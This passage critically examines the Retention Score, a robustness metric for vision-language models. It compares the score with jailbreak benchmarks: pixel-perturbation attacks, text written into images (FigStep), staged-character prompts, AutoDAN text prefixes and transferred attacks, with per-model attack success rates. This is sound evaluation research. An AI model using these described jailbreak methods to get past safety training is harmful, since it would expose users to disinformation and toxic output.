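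The cause of the drop is less certain. Li and colleagues attribute LLaVA's drop to the further training of its language model, and InstructBLIP's to the connecting component that processes the instruction. The prompt format could also explain some of InstructBLIP's drop. Qi and colleagues note that InstructBLIP passes text to Vicuna without the usual chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Li and colleagues don't say whether they ran the plain Vicuna with its template. If they did, part of the difference may be unrelated to vision. Running the plain Vicuna both with and without the template would show how much the template matters.

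### GPT-4V and Gemini

For the commercial models, Li and colleagues used 100 faces per group and 20 prompts, for a total of 2,000 replies per group. GPT-4V has an average Retention-I of 1.206, close to the maximum of 1.253. Gemini lets developers choose how much harmful content to block, and its score rises from 0.247 with blocking off to 1.193 with "few" blocked, 1.238 with "some" and 1.245 with "most".

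When Gemini blocked a prompt, Li and colleagues counted this as a reply with zero toxicity, which earns the maximum local score. This is reasonable for rating the product that a customer uses, but it means that the score includes the filter along with the model. The filter's share is large. If the replies that got through stayed the same, Gemini must have blocked at least 75 percent of the inputs at the "few" setting to go from 0.247 to 1.193. (Each blocked input can add at most 1.253 to the total, and the average rose by 0.946.)

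The high score doesn't show how well the filter would work against an altered image. A filter could block most of these provocative prompts based on their text alone. Li and colleagues ran no attack on the commercial models, so there is no ASR to compare the scores with.

In both the preprint and the AAAI version, the paper's text also wrongly places GPT-4V's robustness between Gemini's "some" and "most" settings. In the paper's own table, it lies between "few" and "some", both on average and in every face group. The difference from "few" is only 0.013, so a ranking of the two would be fragile.

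### Run times

Li and colleagues measured the run times on four A800 GPUs. The ratios here are calculated from their figures in minutes.

| Model | Retention-I | Image attack | Ratio | Retention-T | Text attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43 | 507 | 11.7 | 1,482 | 2,928 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | 33 | 1,005 | 30.9 | 1,449 | 2,925 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 106 | 493 | 4.6 | 1,511 | 2,961 | 2.0 |

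Retention-I is about 5 to 31 times faster than the image attack. Retention-T is only about twice as fast as the text attack and takes roughly a day per model, probably because its judge, the large Llama model, writes an analysis of every reply.

These ratios depend on the sample sizes. Halving the number of faces would roughly halve the time for Retention-I but make the score noisier. The time for the attack depends on the number of images attacked and the number of optimisation steps allowed. A faster attack-based test is also possible, because Qi and colleagues designed the attack so that one attacked image can serve for many prompts.

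### Ordinary toxicity as a rival explanation

The rankings might match even if the score contains no information about attacks. Retention-I is high when a model gives non-toxic replies to ordinary faces. A model that often writes toxic text without an attack will probably also do so under attack. The score would still predict the ASR if the attack raised every model's toxicity by the same amount or had no effect.

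Li and colleagues could have tested this by reporting the share of toxic replies to clean images, using the same prompts and the same judge. Without this control, an ASR of 58.4 percent for LLaVA could mean that the attack is very effective or that LLaVA already gave toxic replies without it.

The published scores and attack success rates are compatible even with an attack that had no effect. MiniGPT-4's score of 0.577 corresponds to an average clipped margin of 0.46. Each reply contributes at most 1 to this average, so at least 46 percent of the replies were non-toxic and at most 54 percent were toxic. The same calculation gives a maximum of 59 percent toxic replies for InstructBLIP and 81 percent for LLaVA. All three models' attack success rates are below these limits.

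Qi and colleagues included the missing control, and the attack does have an effect in their experiments. They tested the same three model families on all 1,225 "challenging" RealToxicityPrompts and scored the replies with Perspective API. The table shows the percentage of replies with at least one of six toxic attributes. Each limit is the largest permitted change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

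| Model | Clean image | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 61.3 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA | 9.2 | 30.3 | 52.3 | 51.5 |

These results partly support the rival explanation, since LLaVA is the least toxic model on clean images and at every limit. But a low rate of toxic replies to clean images is a poor guide to how much an attack can achieve. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are nearly tied on clean images and 7.7 points apart when attacked at a limit of 16, and LLaVA's advantage over MiniGPT-4 shrinks from 25.6 points to 7.1 at a limit of 32.

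The ASR ranking also depends on the attack's limit. InstructBLIP is the most vulnerable model at a limit of 16, and MiniGPT-4 is the most vulnerable at 64. Li and colleagues compared Retention-I with the attack only at a limit of 16, where MiniGPT-4 was less vulnerable than InstructBLIP. A stronger attack might have reversed the order of these two models, so that the ASR ranking no longer matched the Retention-I ranking.

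LLaVA's position here is the opposite of its position in Li and colleagues' image test, where it was the most toxic model. The two teams probably used different models under the same name. Qi and colleagues built theirs on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and left the language model unchanged to preserve its safety training, whereas Li and colleagues describe theirs as fine-tuned. The prompts and starting images also differed.

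*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft jailbreak benchmark that covers VLMs, includes the no-attack control in its measurement. Its "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same evaluator for both. Calculated from the results of Qi and colleagues at a limit of 16, the gap is 18.8 points for MiniGPT-4, 21.1 for LLaVA and 27.1 for InstructBLIP. LLaVA is still the safest model under attack, but MiniGPT-4's share of safe replies falls the least. Showing that the Retention Score measures resistance to attack would require evidence that it predicts this gap, or that it predicts the ASR better than the clean toxicity rate does.

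### Replication after Perspective API closes

Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026, so anyone who wants to add the control has very little time. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. The shutdown affects the Retention-I scores and the ASRs in the image test, which both rely on the service's ratings.

Hartmann and colleagues have released the service's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets. These scores help with checking results on those texts, but a replication of Retention-I produces new replies that need new ratings.

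Researchers can still repeat the comparison of the open-source models with another judge if they use it for every model and for both the score and the attack, but the ranking might change. In the rescoring study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, just switching to a later version of Perspective API changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

The main open alternative is Detoxify, a classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Its advantage is that researchers can keep a fixed version. Qi and colleagues used it alongside Perspective API, and the two gave different results for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the models closest in Retention-I. On clean images, Perspective API finds toxic attributes in about 34 to 35 percent of replies from both models, while Detoxify finds them in 29.1 percent for MiniGPT-4 and 36.4 percent for InstructBLIP.

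The test of the commercial models can no longer be rerun and corrected because the models are unavailable. OpenAI shut down the preview version of GPT-4V on December 6, 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Google ended access to Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision outside its Vertex AI cloud platform on July 12, 2024, and Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists April 21, 2025, as the final retirement date.

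Retention-T uses a Llama model as its judge and does not depend on Perspective API. Researchers can download and run the model themselves, so they can repeat the text test if they can find out how Li and colleagues converted its grades into probabilities.

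## How the score relates to jailbreak attacks and safety benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the Retention Score with only one image attack and one text attack. Attackers can jailbreak a VLM by making small changes to an image's pixels, adding or rewriting text in the prompt, or using images that show the harmful request as writing or as a staged scene. Benchmarks show that models that resist one kind of attack often fail against another. A radius of at most 1.253 would cover very little of this range of attacks, even if the certificate were valid.

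Attackers don't always need access to the model they are targeting. They can develop an attack on a similar model and transfer it, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Retention Score's, explain in their survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*. This makes some benchmark results hard to interpret.

### Small changes to pixels

The image attack in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* limits the change to each colour value, whereas the Retention Score is supposed to limit the L2 norm of the whole change. To compare them, take MiniGPT-4, which receives images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack may change each value by up to 16/255. If it uses this allowance in full, the L2 norm of the change is

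√150,528 × 16/255 ≈ 24.3.

This is 19 times the highest possible score and 42 times MiniGPT-4's Retention-I of 0.577. An actual attack may use less than its full allowance, but to stay within a radius of 1.253 it would have to change the colour values by less than one step out of 255 on average. Changing every value by one step, which nobody would notice, has a norm of 1.52, and turning a single black pixel white has a norm of 1.73.

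This attack could therefore have any success rate, even 100%, against a model with a true certified radius of 0.577. The attack results can't confirm or refute the certificate, and the only link between the score and the attack is a correlation across three models. Valid smoothing certificates have the same problem with attacks of this size, since the average image radius of 3.99 that Delattre and colleagues report is also far below 24.3.

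Qi and colleagues make a more basic objection to small radii. An attacker who uploads an image to jailbreak a model doesn't need it to look innocent, so the image doesn't have to stay close to any original. In their manual check, MiniGPT-4 complied with requests for disinformation 48.9 percent of the time when given an ordinary image, 58.9 percent with an image attacked at a limit of 16, and 91.1 percent with no limit.

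Another reason Retention-I may reveal little about altered images is that it uses only images generated by Stable Diffusion. Their test of a defence suggests that such images are unlikely to contain the patterns the attack relies on. They added noise to the attacked images and had Stable Diffusion reconstruct them. For images attacked without a limit, the share of toxic replies fell from 66.0 percent to between 31.0 and 33.8 percent, depending on the amount of noise, which is about the same as for a clean image (34.8 percent). The defence was less reliable at a limit of 16, where the share fell from 53.6 percent to between 37.5 and 49.8 percent.

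### Added or rewritten text

AutoDAN, the text attack Li and colleagues used, puts a passage of text in front of the harmful request. Whether a Retention-T radius could cover this depends on how far the passage moves the prompt's vector, which they don't report. The distance is probably not small, because the decoder has to reproduce the prompt from the encoder's output, so that output must contain information about the whole passage. BART also produces a separate vector for each token, and Li and colleagues don't explain how to measure the distance between prompts of different lengths.

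Anyone with the attack prompts could choose a distance measure, encode each request with and without the passage, and compare the distances with the scores. If the typical distance were 10, even LLaVA's Retention-T of 0.342, the highest of the three, would provide no information about the attack.

Li and colleagues suggested a certificate based on the L0 norm, which counts changed words. Its radius would at least be easy to interpret, since a radius of three would mean that changing three or fewer words could not jailbreak the model. This would help against attacks that swap a word or two, but other attacks add a much longer passage. The text attack that Qi and colleagues ran for comparison used 32 tokens and raised MiniGPT-4's share of toxic replies from 34.8 to 54.8 percent, about as much as the image attack at a limit of 16. The joint certificate from Delattre and colleagues covers about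 three appended tokens on average.

### Images that contain the request

Some attacks move the harmful request from the prompt into the image, so that the text prompt looks harmless. FigStep puts the request in the image as text, and Visual-RolePlay combines text with a picture of a fictional character. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MMJ-Bench*, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, that these attacks are based on the idea that developers have trained VLMs mainly to refuse harmful text and that this training doesn't fully extend to images.

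Black writing that covers 5 percent of a white 224-by-224 image changes it by about 87 in the L2 norm, so no small radius could include such an image. The attack also changes the image and the prompt together. Retention-I varies only the image and Retention-T only the prompt, so even two valid certificates of this kind would not cover the combination.

The inputs used to compute the score don't test this weakness either. The portraits contain no writing, and in Retention-T the harmful request is in the prompt, where the model's safety training is likely to be strongest.

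### Resistance to different attacks

Weng and colleagues tested six open-source VLMs on 200 harmful requests. The table shows the ASR for three of their attacks, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Writing in the image (FigStep) | Pixel changes, limit of 16 | Pixel changes developed on the target (AttackVLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 85.5% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 84.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
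| InstructBLIP | 54.0% | 41.0% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 45.0% | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 22.0% | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 19.5% | 42.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen-VL is the safest model against pixel changes and the most vulnerable to writing in the image (FigStep). The larger MiniGPT-4 shows almost the reverse pattern. The rank correlation between FigStep and either pixel attack, calculated from the table, is −0.31. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show no sign that resistance to one kind of attack carries over to the other. Because the attacks rank the models differently, no single score can match all the rankings.

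The two pixel attacks in the table rank the six models in the same order, but pixel attacks don't always produce such similar rankings. When Weng and colleagues raised the limit from 16 to 64, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the old one.

At the limit of 16, Weng and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with images made on InstructBLIP, and the other models with images made on MiniGPT-4. Qwen-VL's ASR could therefore be low simply because the images transferred badly. AttackVLM's ASR on Qwen-VL is also low, even though it queries the target model directly, which makes this explanation less likely. An attack that used Qwen-VL's weights might still succeed more often.

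Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs, including commercial ones, in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to decide whether each jailbreak had succeeded, and reported the percentage of attacked requests that each model refused. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Writing in the image | Staged character | Transferred pixel changes |
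|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.0% | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38.0% | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 30.5% | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 29.5% | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 96.5% |

GLM-4V-Plus refused 92.5 percent of the requests with adversarial images but only 2.5 percent of those with a staged character. The 92.5 percent figure probably overstates its resistance to adversarial images, because Huang and colleagues made them all on MiniGPT-4, and an attack can be considerably weaker when transferred to another model. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, images made on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of toxic replies from 9.2 to 17.9 percent, while images made on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3 percent.

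The other two columns don't have this problem, and their results also differ widely. Claude 3 Haiku refused far more requests with a staged character than with writing, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the opposite. The two Llama models are fairly close on writing but 75 points apart on staged characters. A model's resistance can therefore differ even between two attacks that both put the request into the image.

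These VLMs date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. They are still newer than the five models Li and colleagues published scores for.

### What MMJ-Bench adds

MMJ-Bench also measures how useful a model is for normal tasks, using MM-Vet, a test of skills such as recognising objects, reading text in images and doing arithmetic. The Retention Score does not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would get the maximum score if the judge rated refusals as completely safe.

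The difference matters for comparing defences. Weng and colleagues tested four. Fine-tuning LLaVA 1.5 on a safety data set called VLGuard reduced the ASR of every attack to zero and left the model's MM-Vet score at 0.31. CIDER, a detector for altered images, reduced the ASR to zero for three of the four pixel attacks tested, but MM-Vet fell to 0.19. Weng and colleagues think such detectors mistake many ordinary inputs for jailbreaks. These false alarms could raise a Retention Score, because Li and colleagues counted Gemini's blocked prompts as perfectly safe replies.

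A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand the attack. When FigStep presented a request as text in an image, InstructBLIP repeated the text, and MiniGPT-4 apologised that it couldn't generate an image, although the request hadn't asked for one. Weng and colleagues therefore warn that a lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean better safety training. The same warning applies to the Retention Score, because an irrelevant reply raises the score if the judge finds it harmless. MM-Vet helps identify such cases. The larger MiniGPT-4 scores only 0.20 on it, compared with 0.49 for Qwen-VL.

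Weng and colleagues also report results from a second judge, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which gives FigStep an ASR of 42.0 percent on Qwen-VL, compared with 85.5 percent under GPT-4. They say the results differ because GPT-4 counts a description of the harmful writing as harmful, while the classifier checks whether the response answers the request. The Retention Score would be just as sensitive to the choice of judge, but Li and colleagues used only one judge for each version of the score.

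MMJ-Bench's main results don't include an ASR without an attack, so they don't show how much each attack raised it.

It could still provide a better test of the Retention Score than the original comparison of three models. Researchers could compute both versions of the score for the six models and check which attacks each version predicts. At a limit of 16, the larger MiniGPT-4 has a higher ASR than InstructBLIP, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, which gives some reason to doubt the score. However, the two studies used different requests, and Weng and colleagues used transferred images.

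### The GRE Score

Li and colleagues tested *GRE Score*, their text-only metric, on more models. They evaluated eight models on five dimensions that cover areas including ethics, safety and possible misuse. The metric uses refusal margins, which suit requests for dangerous help better than toxicity ratings do.

They report that their ranking is consistent with the attack-based ranking in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark for language models, and that their method is 5 to 8 times faster than traditional evaluation. Eight models can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so a close match would be much stronger evidence than a match for three models. But even a close match wouldn't show that the score measures more than how a model behaves without an attack.

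All eight models did worse on robustness and privacy than on the other dimensions, and larger models did not always do better. These results do not show whether the approach works for images.

NeurIPS listed *GRE Score*, by Li and colleagues, in 2024, the same year as *Retention Score*. *GRE Score* is therefore not strictly a successor to *Retention Score*, although it appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026.

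### Use by other researchers

Neither MMJ-Bench nor the benchmark by Huang and colleagues reports a Retention Score for any model. Huang and colleagues mention the score in one sentence of their overview of VLM jailbreak evaluation, but they count refusals in their own tests. Their mention is not independent, because Pin-Yu Chen co-authored both their paper and the Retention Score paper. In the summary of their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues list metrics that include ASR, toxicity scores, and the number of queries and time an attack takes, but no margin or certified radius. None of these works tests or criticises the Retention Score.
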